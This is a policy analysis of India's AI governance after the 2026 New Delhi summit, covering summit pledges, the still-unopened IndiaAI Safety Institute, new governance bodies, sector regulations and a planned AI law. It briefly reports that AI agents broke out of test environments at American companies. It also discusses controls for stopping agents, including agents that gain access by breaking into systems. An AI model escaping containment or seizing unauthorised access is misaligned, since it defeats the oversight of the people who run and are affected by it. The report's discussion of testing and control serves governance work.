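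DGA Group took the pledge to mean that safety testing would extend to more languages, but the pledge refers to "effectiveness", which a company could demonstrate without any safety testing. The developer of the imaginary farm chatbot from the previous section could write 1,000 questions about cotton pests in Marathi, score the answers, publish the results and fairly claim to have kept the pledge. It could do this without checking whether the model refuses, in Marathi, a request for a poison recipe that it refuses in English. Safeguards tested mostly in English may well be weaker in other languages, so the refusal test matters as much for inclusion as the cotton pest test. A company could run both under the same pledge.

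Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI regulation, told Nolan that it was "a good sign" that there were any commitments at all. He hoped they would begin a process leading to binding international agreements.

### The Charter and the two Commons

The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is a voluntary framework for widening access to the basic resources needed to build AI, such as computing power and datasets, encouraging innovation that suits local needs, and making national AI industries more resilient. Twenty-five countries and international organisations endorsed it, according to Singh and colleagues, compared with 92 for the Declaration. So most governments were willing to take note of the Charter but did not sign it.

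The Charter addresses a real imbalance. Nolan reports that the United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. But the Charter is voluntary, so it does not oblige anyone with chips to share them, and the Declaration's endorsers avoided the subject of concentration altogether.

The Global AI Impact Commons is further along. It is an online collection of AI projects that have already produced measurable benefits in areas such as farming, health care, education and the courts. Each entry uses a standard format to list the project's results, its partners, and the money, staff and technology it needed, so that officials elsewhere can judge whether to copy it. One entry covers Adalat AI, a tool used in Indian courtrooms. Its developers are now piloting it in Africa, where some countries share India's common-law tradition and the tool's modest requirements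 are an advantage.

Singh and colleagues see two weaknesses in the collection. Keeping it up to date takes permanent staff and funding, and its editors have not set out to include failures. For a health ministry choosing a diagnostic tool, the second seems to me more serious in practice, because the ministry needs to know how often similar tools disappointed the hospitals that bought them.

The shared safety toolkit is the Trusted AI Commons. The working group on safe and trusted AI proposed it as a global store of resources for testing, evaluating and deploying AI systems in the Global South. Under the Declaration, it is meant to collect tools, benchmarks and best practices that anyone can adapt. A regulator in Nairobi or Dhaka could start from an existing bias test instead of paying for a new one. The Commons had not launched publicly when DGA Group wrote its assessment in late February.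 DGA Group also reported that the EU had withheld support from some of the summit's projects because it thought they duplicated UN work.

### From safety to adoption?

Most analysts concluded that the focus of the summits had changed. Brookings described a move away from AI safety towards diffusion, adoption and development. IAPS contrasted the mild Declaration with what executives were saying that week. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that early forms of superintelligence might be a couple of years away, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, could arrive within five years. Altman also called for an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Declaration that governments endorsed included none of this.

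Singh and colleagues accept that the subject changed and mostly approve. They argue that getting AI to people who lack it is a legitimate basis for international cooperation, and that governments need not settle the safety questions first. Most of the countries at the summit will use AI systems that other countries build, so decisions about adopting AI are more immediate for them than decisions about training frontier models. But a country that only buys models is still exposed to their failures, and has less power than the producers to address them. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that these risks were missing from the official outcome.

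Ashley Casovan, who runs the AI governance centre at IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, attended sessions throughout the week and had a different impression. She wrote in *Notes from the AI Governance Center* that she had heard much more about global cooperation and shared tools than she expected, and that it "almost seemed like a shift back" to the original British summit. Brookings reported similar conversations at side events, where researchers complained that models were becoming too capable for the tests meant to measure them.

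Casovan is probably right about the sessions, and the Trusted AI Commons gives her view some support in the official text. But testing at Bletchley meant that a government examined a company's newest model before the public could use it, whereas a library of benchmarks mainly helps people who have already decided to use a model and want to know how well it works for them. The library does not provide the model access or computing power they would need to run the tests.

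Evaluating AI models is expensive, and large companies and state-backed institutes do most of it. In Singh and colleagues' collection, Bharadwaj therefore suggests that Switzerland use the 2027 summit to explore an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics centre. The laboratory would audit models independently and give developing countries and startups access to evaluation tools.

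## Does the IndiaAI Safety Institute exist yet?

The IndiaAI Safety Institute, which Vaishnaw announced at the end of January 2025, is supposed to be India's answer to the shortage of independent testing. By early December 2026 it had a mandate, had called for partners and had advertised for a director. It does not appear to have named any partners, set up a laboratory or published a test of any model.

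### The mandate and the cells

IndiaAI set out the institute's mandate in May 2025, when it invited organisations to become partners. The institute is to:

- do research and development on Indian tools, benchmarks and measurement systems that reduce AI risks
- write frameworks, guidelines, protocols and best practices for governing AI in India
- run training and awareness programmes
- strengthen India's preparedness for "next-generation AI systems"

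Most of this mandate would suit any university centre for responsible AI. The item on next-generation systems comes closest to the worries that led Britain to found its institute, but IndiaAI does not say which systems it means or what preparing for them would involve. The mandate also includes building benchmarks, but IndiaAI does not say the institute will use them to test models.

The institute has a hub-and-spoke design, with a small central office and a network of partner organisations. According to the launch notice from NeGD (2025), the government's e-governance division, the IndiaAI Mission "incubates" the institute, and partners take up projects under the Mission's safety pillar. Each partner sets up an IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell on its own premises. The central office assigns work based on each partner's expertise and the areas it offered to cover, and can change the assignments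 as needs change. For example, a university with a good speech-technology group might begin by measuring how often voice assistants mishear medical questions in Tamil, and later move on to scams that use cloned voices.

Public and private universities, research institutes, government agencies, companies, trusts and startups could apply if they had AI expertise and suitable infrastructure. Each could submit one proposal, and IndiaAI encouraged joint bids. The call opened on 9 May 2025, and IndiaAI extended the deadline from 9 June to 9 July.

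IndiaAI does not seem to have announced which partners it chose. Rudra Chaudhuri, a policy analyst who argued for the institute in Hindustan Times in October 2026, wrote that it had "drawn a range of proposals" but mentioned no partners. The safety pillar has funded 13 projects, but winning a grant did not make a university a cell of the institute. Eight of the projects came from the first funding round, and a committee picked the other five from more than 400 proposals in the second (Press Information Bureau, 2025).

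### No power to demand a model

IndiaAI makes the institute responsible for "protecting Indian citizens from any harm from the use of AI", but the institute has no power over companies. It can produce tools, guidelines and standards, which companies can ignore. It has no right to examine a model before release or to see the records of one already on sale.

Suppose a cell tested the imaginary cotton-farming chatbot and found that a fifth of its answers to Bhili speakers were unsafe. The institute could publish the finding, write to the agriculture ministry and ask the company to fix the problem. If the company refused and no regulator had a rule to apply, farmers would go on using the chatbot.

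The British institute does useful work without regulatory powers, so an Indian one could too, but it would need to give companies a reason to share their models. Britain can offer them engineers who may find flaws that the companies' own staff missed. India can offer the goodwill of a government with one of the world's largest AI markets, but its institute does not yet have engineers of that kind.

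### Established, launched or under consideration

Officials have given contradictory accounts of the institute's status. Less than four months after the announcement, IndiaAI's call for partners said that the institute "has been established". Vaishnaw described AI policy to the lower house of parliament on 30 July 2025, according to LatestLY's *India to Host AI Impact Summit in February 2026* (2025). In what appears to be the same written reply, reported by Lokmat Times, the government said that India had established the institute and that its projects included bias mitigation, machine unlearning and watermarking.

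That claim is weak. MeitY had listed the bias and unlearning projects in parliament on 20 December 2024, about six weeks before Vaishnaw announced the institute. The government was crediting the institute with grants that the safety pillar had already made.

Parliament received another ambiguous account in March 2026, in the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026). The report reproduces a submission in which MeitY said that the institute "has been launched" and, in the next sentence, that it "will be set up" on a hub-and-spoke model. The second sentence matches the launch notice almost word for word. The submission also describes the Paris summit of February 2025 as recent, so officials probably wrote it that spring, which makes it poor evidence of the institute's status in March 2026.

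A Press Information Bureau document for the February 2026 summit listed the safety institute among the "new institutions" India was establishing, along with a governance group and an expert committee. MeitY did not set up the group or the committee until April, according to Mint, so the list evidently included bodies that were still only planned.

That month, Raman Jit Singh Chima of the digital-rights group Access Now said in ThePrint's *Budget 2026 allocates Rs 1,000 crore for IndiaAI Mission* (2026) that the government had proposed an institute and later said it would be virtual, and that it was unclear how much the government had spent on it. "Virtual" would be a fair description if the partners' cells existed and all the institute's staff worked in them. The budget doesn't show spending on the institute, because the ministry's accounts, as Takshashila Institution reproduces them, have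 one line for the whole Mission.

Sixteen months after its launch, the institute was still looking for a director to finalise its scope of work, establish its partnerships and recruit its researchers, engineers and policy specialists. Digital India Corporation's *Director* (2026) advertised the job as a contract post in New Delhi and invited applications until 2 June 2026.

The advertisement was more ambitious than the mandate. It put the director in charge of evaluating models and red-teaming them (deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses), which is much closer to what the British institute does.

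The Mission incubating the institute had also been without a permanent head. Hindustan Times' *India AI Mission gets new CEO* reported that the post had been vacant since Abhishek Singh, who was chief executive at the launch, left the ministry. In June 2026 the government gave the post to Saurabh Vijay in addition to his existing job running the authority responsible for Aadhaar, the biometric identity system that covers most Indians.

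In September the Mission was looking for a manager for the entire safety pillar. Digital India Corporation's *General Manager* (2026) listed ten duties, one of which was to support the "establishment and build-out" of the institute, including its "institutional design". The manager would also lead the evaluation of AI models, oversee grants, manage partnerships and prepare briefing notes for officials.

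On 7 October, Sudeep Shrivastava, the Mission's chief operating officer, said the Mission planned to add to its 13 safety projects after the institute was formally established, according to *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (Ayush, 2026). This is the clearest official acknowledgement that the government had not yet formally set up the institute.

In late November, NDTV cited unnamed officials as saying that an AI safety institute was "also being considered" as part of the planned regulatory framework. The officials may have meant a new body, perhaps one established by law, or they may not have thought that the 2025 announcement had produced an institute. Anthropic's statement on 3 December that it looked forward to working with the institute once it was operational is consistent with either explanation.

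### Why it is taking so long

MeitY has explained the Mission's slow spending, but not specifically the institute's delay. By December 2025 the Mission had spent Rs 256.86 crore of that year's revised Rs 800 crore budget, according to ThePrint (2026). Officials told a parliamentary committee that setting up institutions, consulting stakeholders and finalising guidelines had taken time.

The explanation is plausible for an institute that has to hire scientists on government contracts. But the Mission passed its GPU target during the same period. This suggests that the government gave computing a higher priority, though the comparison is a little unfair because renting chips from cloud companies is easier than building a research team.

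Britain moved much faster. *India's AI Safety Institute* (Sahiba, 2024) reports that the British institute began in April 2023 as a taskforce that the government ran like a startup, with flexible hiring. By June 2024, about 14 months later, it had tested five models. Fourteen months after Vaishnaw's announcement, the Indian government had not yet advertised for a director. Chaudhuri describes the British body, now the AI Security Institute, as probably the most capable in the world and notes its partnerships with Google DeepMind and other companies.

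Money is part of the difference. The safety pillar's Rs 20.46 crore comes to about Rs 4.1 crore a year, enough to employ ten engineers at Rs 40 lakh (4 million rupees) each. Hiring them would leave nothing for the cells or the 13 projects that already draw on the same budget, even if the compute pillar supplied the chips.

### The argument of 2024

When MeitY consulted on the institute in October 2024, people disagreed little about its powers but more about its structure. The fullest public account of the arguments comes from a roundtable that built on the consultation. Ikigai Law's *India's AI Safety Institute* (2025) reports that more than 20 people from industry, government, embassies, universities, think tanks and civil society took part.

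The participants agreed that the institute should do research, write guidance on testing and develop voluntary standards. It should leave enforcement to existing bodies rather than be a regulator like the EU's AI Office. Some thought that a clear division of roles would make companies more willing to talk to the institute. A developer might disclose a flaw if it expects advice rather than a fine.

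The agreement is less impressive than it sounds because Ikigai Law, which advises technology companies, chose the guests. The participants also wanted testing to continue after a product's release. One compared this to reviewing a new employee's work over time rather than judging them once at the interview. But an adviser, unlike a manager, can see a company's system only for as long as the company allows it. Anyone who wants continuous monitoring has to explain how the monitor will keep its access after it starts finding problems.

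Several participants preferred a hybrid structure, with central coordination and regional centres that could draw on experts in fields such as farming and health care. Others discussed a consortium of universities, companies and government bodies, or a more decentralised structure that would build on existing programmes. Participants worried about shortages of data, computing power and skilled people, and concluded that an Indian institute should look for low-cost methods that could work at scale.

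Jameela Sahiba, of the New Delhi think tank The Dialogue, had made a similar case for a hub-and-spoke structure. She wanted the hub to set the agenda and the spokes to represent startups, large firms, universities, civil society and government. She also thought India should focus on how sectors such as finance and health care use AI. Her proposal depended on the institute having ample funding and researchers who kept up with new harms. The government adopted the structure but did not provide that kind of funding.

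Sahiba also pointed to the American institute, which had gathered more than 280 organisations into a consortium. This supports her point about breadth, but that consortium formed around an established standards agency with its own scientists, whereas India would be inviting partners to join a centre it had not yet staffed.

### Chaudhuri's case for urgency

Chaudhuri is a vice president at Global Innovation Square, an initiative linked to the think tank ORF. After a summer in which AI agents broke out of their test environments, he argued for moving quickly and gave four reasons.

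His first reason concerned the Indian market. No Indian body, public or private, is dedicated solely to testing the models that companies release to Indian users, and he said officials and executives constantly ask whether those models are safe and work in Indian languages. This reason doesn't depend on any forecast about how powerful AI will become. He added that researchers are working on Indian benchmarks, but that a benchmark's usefulness depends on the institution that can test models against it. Mayank Vatsa, an AI researcher at IIT Jodhpur, was harsher, saying at the same event as Shrivastava that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark till date".

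Chaudhuri argues that the armed forces are considering AI for everything from payroll to targeting, and that the company selling a system should not be the only one to vet it. Independent vetting is needed. ThePrint's *India developing lethal autonomous weapon systems, database of citizens’ crime risk* (2026) reported from the Standing Committee's findings that India was developing autonomous weapons without an AI law. But an institute that invites startups and universities to host its cells is a poor place to examine secret weapons software. The forces would need a separate defence laboratory, or a group of security-cleared staff at the hub.

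The argument about international rules is the one that best supports his urgency. Chaudhuri lists several places where standards are emerging:

- the working groups of Pax Silica, an initiative led by the United States
- the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance
- the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China leads
- the frontier companies, which may agree on principles among themselves

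India participates in most of these forums, but its negotiators would be more persuasive if the country had its own test results. An institute that opened in 2029 could still protect Indian users, but it would be too late to influence standards that others had settled in 2027.

Finally, he thinks India could become the first trusted country in the Global South to set benchmarks for developing countries, whose languages and risks get little attention in London or San Francisco. This is probably the weakest of his reasons, because a health ministry in Kenya would learn very little from a test of medical advice in Marathi. But India could share its methods, which might be useful to countries with many languages and few evaluators.

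Chaudhuri compares the institute in importance to the Atomic Energy Commission of 1948 and the space agency ISRO, which dates from 1969, and wants a scientist of similar stature to lead it. The comparison is useful for arguing about rank and budgets, but it fits the work less well, because those organisations built technology and a safety institute has to judge technology built by others, including the government. According to a lawyer whom NDTV quoted, the IndiaAI Mission has selected 20 Indian foundation models for development. The Mission is also incubating the institute, so if the institute found a serious flaw in one of those models, its staff would be reporting a failure to the people who had paid for the model. Chaudhuri says that the institute should not be one more unit inside a ministry, and this conflict of interest is a better reason for that than prestige.

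### One laboratory or many cells?

Cells make the most sense when the work divides into separate pieces. Suppose the institute wanted to know whether ten AI models give dangerous medical advice in 12 Indian languages. The hub could write 500 questions and send them to 12 universities, each covering one language. Local speakers would translate the questions and grade the answers, and the hub could then combine the grades. Each cell would have 5,000 answers to read, which would take one person about a month at two minutes each. A laboratory in Delhi would have to find and employ speakers of all 12 languages, while the universities may already have them.

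Cells could also start quickly, because the researchers and buildings are already there. They would spread testing skills beyond the capital, which India needs because it has too few evaluators.

Testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, by contrast, requires secure machines, tools that are ready to use, and testers with enough experience of earlier models to tell an improvement in the model from a weakness in the test. If a company offered the institute two weeks with an unreleased model to see whether it could break into computer networks, the hub might lose the first week choosing a cell and negotiating terms with its university. Companies would also be more reluctant to share an unreleased model if it could leak from more places.

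Spreading scarce experts across a dozen universities will also slow their learning. If 24 good evaluators worked in one building, instead of two in each of 12 cities, they could all check each other's work every day.

The cells may also have conflicts of interest. Companies and startups could apply to become partners, so a firm that sells AI might help write the tests for its own products. Universities would have a similar conflict if they build models with Mission money. The institute could keep cells away from systems they have a stake in, but it would need a hub with enough expertise to notice when a test was too easy.

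The sensible arrangement is therefore for a central team to test frontier models and check the cells' methods, while the cells do the work that depends on languages and sectors. The hub-and-spoke design allows this if the hub employs its own testers, but the 2026 advertisements don't make clear whether it will. The director is to build a team of researchers and engineers, but the general manager is to evaluate models with "technical teams and external evaluators", which could mean that most of the testing happens outside the hub. Given the safety pillar's present budget, the hub seems more likely to mainly hand out grants, which the pillar already does.

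Meanwhile, part of the institute's job has gone to MeitY's new Technology and Policy Expert Committee. MeitY's top civil servant chairs it, and its members include Ravindran, representatives of industry bodies and the director of IIT Gandhinagar. According to Business Standard's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies, tech oversight*, the committee will assess emerging capabilities and identify risks and regulatory gaps. It can read what companies and foreign institutes publish about new models, but it will have no laboratory of its own to check those claims until the institute opens.

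## What did hosting the summit change inside India?

Hosting the summit led to few changes inside India that officials had not already planned. MeitY created two governance bodies in April 2026, but Ravindran's committee had recommended both the previous November. The biggest domestic change of the year was the government's decision to prepare an AI law. Officials cited cyber threats, deepfakes and the speed of the technology as reasons, and none seems to have linked the decision to anything governments agreed in New Delhi.

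A host government has a strong incentive to save announcements for the week of its summit, so a policy's launch in February is weak evidence that the summit caused it. The table sorts the changes by whether a plan existed beforehand and by the reasons officials gave.

| Change since February 2026 | Origin | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI Governance and Economic Group and its expert committee | Planned before the summit | Ravindran's committee recommended both in November 2025 |
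| Hiring for the safety institute | Planned before the summit | Vaishnaw announced the institute in January 2025 |
| More GPUs | Planned before the summit | The cabinet approved the compute pillar in March 2024 |
| Duties on platforms that carry synthetic content | Planned before the summit | MeitY issued the rules in the month of the summit, so drafting began earlier |
| Health ministry's AI strategy and testing platform | Possibly hastened by it | The ministry launched both in February |
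| Target of training ten million young people in AI skills | Possibly hastened by it | Modi set it in August; skills were a summit theme, but the IndiaAI Mission already had a skills pillar |
| Shared public infrastructure for AI models | Possibly hastened by it | Vaishnaw outlined it at the summit |
| Rules from financial and telecoms regulators | Something else | The regulators were dealing with AI in their own sectors |
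| The planned AI law | Something else | Officials cited new risks and changes in American policy |

### The governance group and its experts

MeitY set up the AI Governance and Economic Group on 13 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology established AI Governance and Economic Group*. The official statement, which the news agency PTI carried in Business Standard's *Govt forms high-level inter-ministerial body to steer AI governance plan*, credited the Governance Guidelines and the Economic Survey, the finance ministry's yearly review of the economy. The Survey's concern with jobs probably explains why the name includes "Economic", since in February the government was still calling the planned body the AI Governance Group.

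Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* lists the group's ten members, all from the government. Vaishnaw chairs the group, Prasada is vice-chair and Krishnan convenes it. The others are the principal scientific adviser, the chief economic adviser, the head of NITI Aayog, the top civil servants for telecommunications, economic affairs, and science and technology, and a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat.

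The group's job includes coordinating sector regulators, but neither the central bank nor the markets regulator is a member. It also has to assess AI's effect on employment without anyone from the labour ministry. The security representative is useful because a powerful model is most likely to cause problems for several ministries at once through cyberattacks.

The group can study emerging risks, propose legal amendments and issue guidelines to make sure companies comply with Indian law. Its terms of reference do not include the power to fine a company, demand access to a model or order anyone to withdraw one. Any such power would have to come from a ministry, a regulator or a new law.

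One of its tasks is to sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", based on data, skills, legal frameworks and the labour market's capacity to adjust. A tool that reads chest scans might go into "deploy" if hospitals had the data and trained staff, while software that would replace thousands of clerks in a town with few other jobs might go into "defer". There is no separate criterion for how likely a system is to fail or be hijacked, so an insecure product could do well on all four.

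Senior officials told Aryan in April that the group would steer most funding towards a few uses in health care, farming and education, with measurable results within 12 to 18 months, or October 2027 at the latest.

The Technology and Policy Expert Committee, which Krishnan chairs, advises the group. Tech Observer's *MeitY Forms Expert Panel to Guide India’s AI Governance Framework* listed Ravindran, Rajat Moona of IIT Gandhinagar, and representatives of three industry associations: Nasscom for software companies, the Data Security Council of India, and MAIT for hardware makers. The committee is also meant to track what other countries are doing and supply material for India's positions in forums such as the G20.

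Industry associations therefore hold three of the five seats below the chair, and consumer groups, trade unions and digital-rights organisations hold none. This matters more because the committee not only tracks technology but also identifies gaps in regulation, which the associations' members would have to pay to fill. Krishnan chairs the experts and convenes the group they advise, and his own minister chairs that group. Advice can reach the group quickly this way, but an expert who thought the ministry was wrong would first have to persuade Krishnan, its top civil servant.

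Neither body appears to have published minutes or recommendations. In April the committee had not announced its first meetings or its priorities, according to Tech Observer. Seven months later, an ORF researcher reviewing the Guidelines' first year in Mint counted the creation of the two bodies as progress but mentioned no meeting or output. The bodies may well have met privately and contributed to the consultation paper, but outsiders cannot tell.

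### What became of the summit's promises

The thirteen companies that signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments have until the 2027 summit in Switzerland to publish their data on how people use AI, so it is too early to call that pledge broken. But the Indian government does not seem to be pressing them. On 8 October, Vaishnaw put the main responsibility for safety, including psychological harm to users, on industry, Business Today reported. On 23 October, he said that the government had "discussed a lot with the tech companies", according to Hindustan Times. Both speeches were obvious occasions to remind companies of their February pledge, but he does not appear to have done so in either.

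The Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful projects, is online. The Trusted AI Commons, which would hold tools for testing AI systems, does not appear to have opened. India's safety institute would be the natural place to host it, because its staff could maintain the tools and help foreign regulators use them, but the institute has not opened.

The investment pledges are the hardest promises to check. Vidhi Udayshankar of the law firm Ikigai Law told NDTV in November that commitments at the summit exceeded $250 billion, but she was counting announcements rather than spending. If that total includes the $210 billion from Reliance and Adani, the two conglomerates account for more than four-fifths of it. Their pledges run for years and, if spent evenly, would come to between $23 billion and $30 billion a year. By late 2026 it would be reasonable to expect building sites and equipment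 orders, though not finished data centres. There seems to be no public register for matching those sites and orders to pledges, or for working out how much the companies would have invested anyway.

Vaishnaw also used the summit to outline a shared public infrastructure for AI, which Outlook Business compared to UPI, the Indian payment system that lets customers of any bank pay each other through any app. Many AI models would run on the shared infrastructure, so a small company could offer an AI service without building its own. In October the government was still working on the project.

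The supply of chips has grown, though this continues a plan from 2024. According to Business Standard, the government asked in October for bids to supply another 10,000 GPUs and intended to take 3,000 for its own use. It also offered to guarantee demand for up to five years so that suppliers could be confident of recovering their costs.

### Which rules already bind

While MeitY debated a law, other parts of the government issued rules, drafts and guidance on AI in their own sectors. Most of the entries in this table come from Mint's review, whose author cautioned that the measures differ in scope and enforceability.

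| Body | Measure in 2026 | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| SEBI, the markets regulator | Extended its rules on retail algorithmic trading to all stockbrokers in April; requires investment advisers to tell clients how far they rely on AI | Yes |
| MeitY | Duties on platforms that carry synthetic content | Yes, for platforms that want to keep their immunity |
| Central government, under consumer law | Rules on algorithmic rankings, misleading search results and sponsored listings in online shops | From January 2027 |
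| Reserve Bank of India | Guidelines on managing the risks of models | Not yet; a draft |
| TRAI, the telecoms regulator | Guidelines on responsible use of AI in networks and services | Not yet; a draft |
| IRDAI, the insurance regulator | A group to study AI governance and the protection of policyholders | No rules so far |
| Health ministry | A national strategy, and a platform for evaluating medical AI | No |
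| CERT-In, the cyber emergency team | A blueprint on AI-assisted threats in May; AI security audit guidelines in November | Guidance |

SEBI's rule for investment advisers shows what a sector regulator can do well. Advisers must disclose their use of AI and remain responsible for the decision, so a client who loses money knows whom to complain to. SEBI could write the rule without knowing anything about how the model works. Kazim Rizvi, founder of the think tank The Dialogue, cited the rule to NDTV as a reason for India to take its time over a general law.

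TRAI's draft of 30 October goes much further. According to Khaitan & Co's *Accountability By Design* (2026), a telecoms company would have to:

- adopt an AI policy that its board has approved, and file it with TRAI within seven working days of its taking effect
- classify each AI system as high, medium or low risk
- appoint a senior executive as AI Governance and Safety Officer, who heads an internal committee
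- keep an inventory of its AI systems, including those it has switched off
- assess a system for accuracy, robustness, fairness and human oversight before deploying or modifying it

Under the draft, the company would be accountable even for systems it had bought. If a phone company licensed software to detect scam callers and the software cut off 10,000 legitimate customers, the phone company could not refer them to the vendor. That would give it a reason to test the software before buying it and to ask for compensation terms in the contract.

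The main weakness is that companies classify their own systems. If a high-risk label brings more work, executives have a reason to choose "medium" instead, and TRAI would need staff who understand AI to challenge that choice.

CERT-In's November guidelines set out risk-based audits, in which auditors give more attention to the systems whose failure would do the most damage. Security auditors normally look for ways an attacker could get into a system. That is a different job from testing what a very capable model could break into, which was the issue in the summer's incidents at American companies.

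The best recent example of the techno-legal approach is MeitY's Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture for AI Training. Lexplosion Solutions' *MeitY Introduces Data Empowerment And Protection Architecture (DEPA) For AI Training* (2026) describes how it works. A hospital that wants to share chest scans first removes identifying details, encrypts the files and records where they came from and who may use them. A startup then applies for access and states its purpose. An electronic contract system checks the request against the hospital's policy. If they match, the startup trains its model inside a secure computing environment without receiving the raw scans. The framework also provides for differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to make it hard to tell from the result whether a particular patient's record was in the data.

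This is better than a privacy rule that depends on inspectors, because a dishonest startup has no scans to copy. But it protects only the data that go into a model. A startup could follow every step with ultrasound images and still produce a model that reveals the sex of a foetus, and somebody would have to examine the finished model to find out.

### How the government came round to a law

On 19 December 2025 the government told the upper house of parliament that India did not need a single AI law covering every sector at that stage, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). Officials changed their position in stages, and ten months later Vaishnaw said the time for such a law had come.

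The legal framework they described to Aryan in April would apply to every company offering AI services in India, including foreign ones. In June Vaishnaw told PTI that the country's information technology law was written long before the rise of AI and that a new framework might be necessary, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). Krishnan went further at a cybersecurity event on 3 July. Kumar's *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (2026) reports him saying that new rules under existing laws had dealt with the early concerns, such as deepfakes, but that "we may need to make a new law". He added that he and Vaishnaw had always said they would look at regulation when the time was right, and that "it appears that the time is getting right".

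Existing law had become awkward partly because it did not clearly settle whether chatbots count as intermediaries. In a parliamentary answer on 29 July, the government said this depends on the nature of the service and the functions it performs, as the news agency ANI reported in *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026).

The answer is sensible but leaves a lot open. A social network carries what its users write, whereas a chatbot composes its own replies and is hard to describe as a carrier. If a court decided that a chatbot was not an intermediary, the company running it would lose an intermediary's immunity but also escape its duties. The government could then have less control over chatbots than over social networks.

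It is less clear why the government changed its mind, and EconoTimes noted that Vaishnaw did not say in October what had prompted him. The incidents in which AI agents broke out of tests at American companies cannot have started the process, because Krishnan was already saying, before the companies disclosed them, that a conversation had "commenced". They may have affected its speed and subject. In early July Krishnan talked about deepfakes and cybersecurity and offered no timetable. By late October Vaishnaw was promising a paper within weeks and talking about control over agents and a way of stopping them.

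In his July remarks about American limits on frontier models, which IANS reported, Krishnan gave one explanation unrelated to accidents. India had worried for years that rules would drive developers elsewhere, but that worry weakens if the country where most leading developers are based is also adding rules.

The summit may have delayed India's move toward an AI law. The government ruled out a law two months before it hosted the heads of the largest AI companies in New Delhi, and its officials were discussing one with reporters two months after the summit. The delay is a guess based on the dates, and no official has confirmed it, but a host hoping for $200 billion of investment had an obvious reason to leave regulation until afterwards.

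### What the law may contain

MeitY had not published its proposals by late November, so everything known about them comes from speeches and unnamed officials. In the fullest account, published by NDTV on 24 November, officials described four parts: support for AI development, including intellectual property and access to computing power; measures to fill gaps in existing laws; a liability framework; and standards for testing AI systems.

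These officials did not want a standalone regime, while Vaishnaw had spoken of a new law. The two positions could be compatible, since parliament could pass a short act that amends the Information Technology Act and adds a few provisions. But a separate act could create a regulator and put duties directly on the companies that develop models, while an amendment would be more likely to keep the law focused on intermediaries. The government has just told parliament that it cannot say in general whether a chatbot is an intermediary.

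**Liability.** Several companies are usually involved in an AI product. Suppose the cotton grower in the farm-advice example follows the chatbot's advice and ruins her crop. The company that built the chatbot should probably pay if it had loaded an outdated table of doses. But if the model's developer changed the model overnight and the new version misread units, it would be unfair to blame the smaller company, which could not have prevented the error. Sagar Vishnoi of Future Shift Labs argued in NDTV's *AI Consultation Paper* that small businesses using a licensed model should share liability with its developer, and should not carry the whole risk when the developer controls the system. The grower cannot know which company was at fault, so a good law would let her claim from the company she dealt with and leave the two companies to divide the cost between themselves.

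**Duties for the most powerful models.** NDTV Profit reported in a mid-November headline that models may have to pass tests before launch, but its unnamed sources mentioned only separate safety requirements and described no tests. Hindustan Times expected a law about harms and no licensing system, based on Vaishnaw's remark that India's bias had always been towards innovation. Compulsory tests before launch would be close to a licence, because a company could not sell a model that failed.

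MeitY would also have to decide which models count as the most powerful. It could set a threshold based on the computing power used in training, which is easy to record but misses small models that perform unusually well. A threshold based on what a model can do would be more accurate, but someone has to test for it, and India's safety institute has no testers yet. India could accept results from developers or foreign institutes, at least at first. Most companies with models above either threshold would be American or Chinese, and they could launch in India last if the tests were slow or unpredictable.

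Vaishnaw wants a way to stop AI agents that go out of control. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, the chief technology officer of the testing company AiEnsured, told NDTV that an operator would have to be able to block an agent's new actions, revoke its access, cancel its waiting jobs and see the status of everything it has started. He added that stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done.

Suppose a bank's agent is paying 1,000 suppliers and an employee stops it after 400 payments because something looks wrong. Without a complete record, nobody knows which payments went through, and restarting the job might pay some suppliers twice. Padmanabhuni therefore wants audit trails, protection against duplicates and recovery procedures, with companies testing these controls in the middle of a task and when one agent hands work to another. He would start with banking and tie the rules to what a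 system has permission to do, so that a company could not avoid them by declining to call its product an agent.

These controls would work well for an agent that makes mistakes, but less well for one that had broken into somebody else's computers, because revoking the access its operator gave it would not remove the access it gained by breaking in. For those cases, a law would also need to require companies to quickly notify whoever is affected. Vishnoi asked for an incident-reporting system, but mainly so that Indian companies could learn from one another.

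Vaishnaw has described a requirement that could take effect without a new law. According to Business Standard, AI companies will have to join an approved panel before they can bid for central or state government projects, a rule meant to ensure that departments use AI safely and within defined parameters. The risk of losing access to government contracts gives companies a reason to comply. How much the panel does for safety will depend on what companies must demonstrate to join, which Vaishnaw does not seem to have explained.

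### When it might arrive

On 8 October Vaishnaw promised the consultation paper within 30 days, and that deadline passed on 7 November. In mid-November, NDTV Profit's sources expected the paper in December at the earliest, followed by perhaps 60 days for comments. They also said the government was considering a bill in the Budget Session, which usually runs from late January to early April.

That would be a tight schedule. If MeitY published on 15 December, a 60-day consultation would close on 13 February, leaving officials about seven weeks to read the responses, settle the text, get cabinet approval and introduce the bill. The officials who spoke to NDTV on 24 November described a longer process, in which the paper was still being vetted internally and had to go to other ministries before publication. They said the legislation would be drafted after the consultation, whereas NDTV Profit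 had reported that a draft law was already in its final stages.

Krishnan was asked about the papers on 25 November, at the launch of a set of Indian-built language and speech models. He said they were in the final stages and would be out shortly, according to Asianet Newsable's *MeitY Secretary Confirms Government AI Regulation Papers Coming Soon*.

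## How does India regulate deepfakes and label AI-made content?

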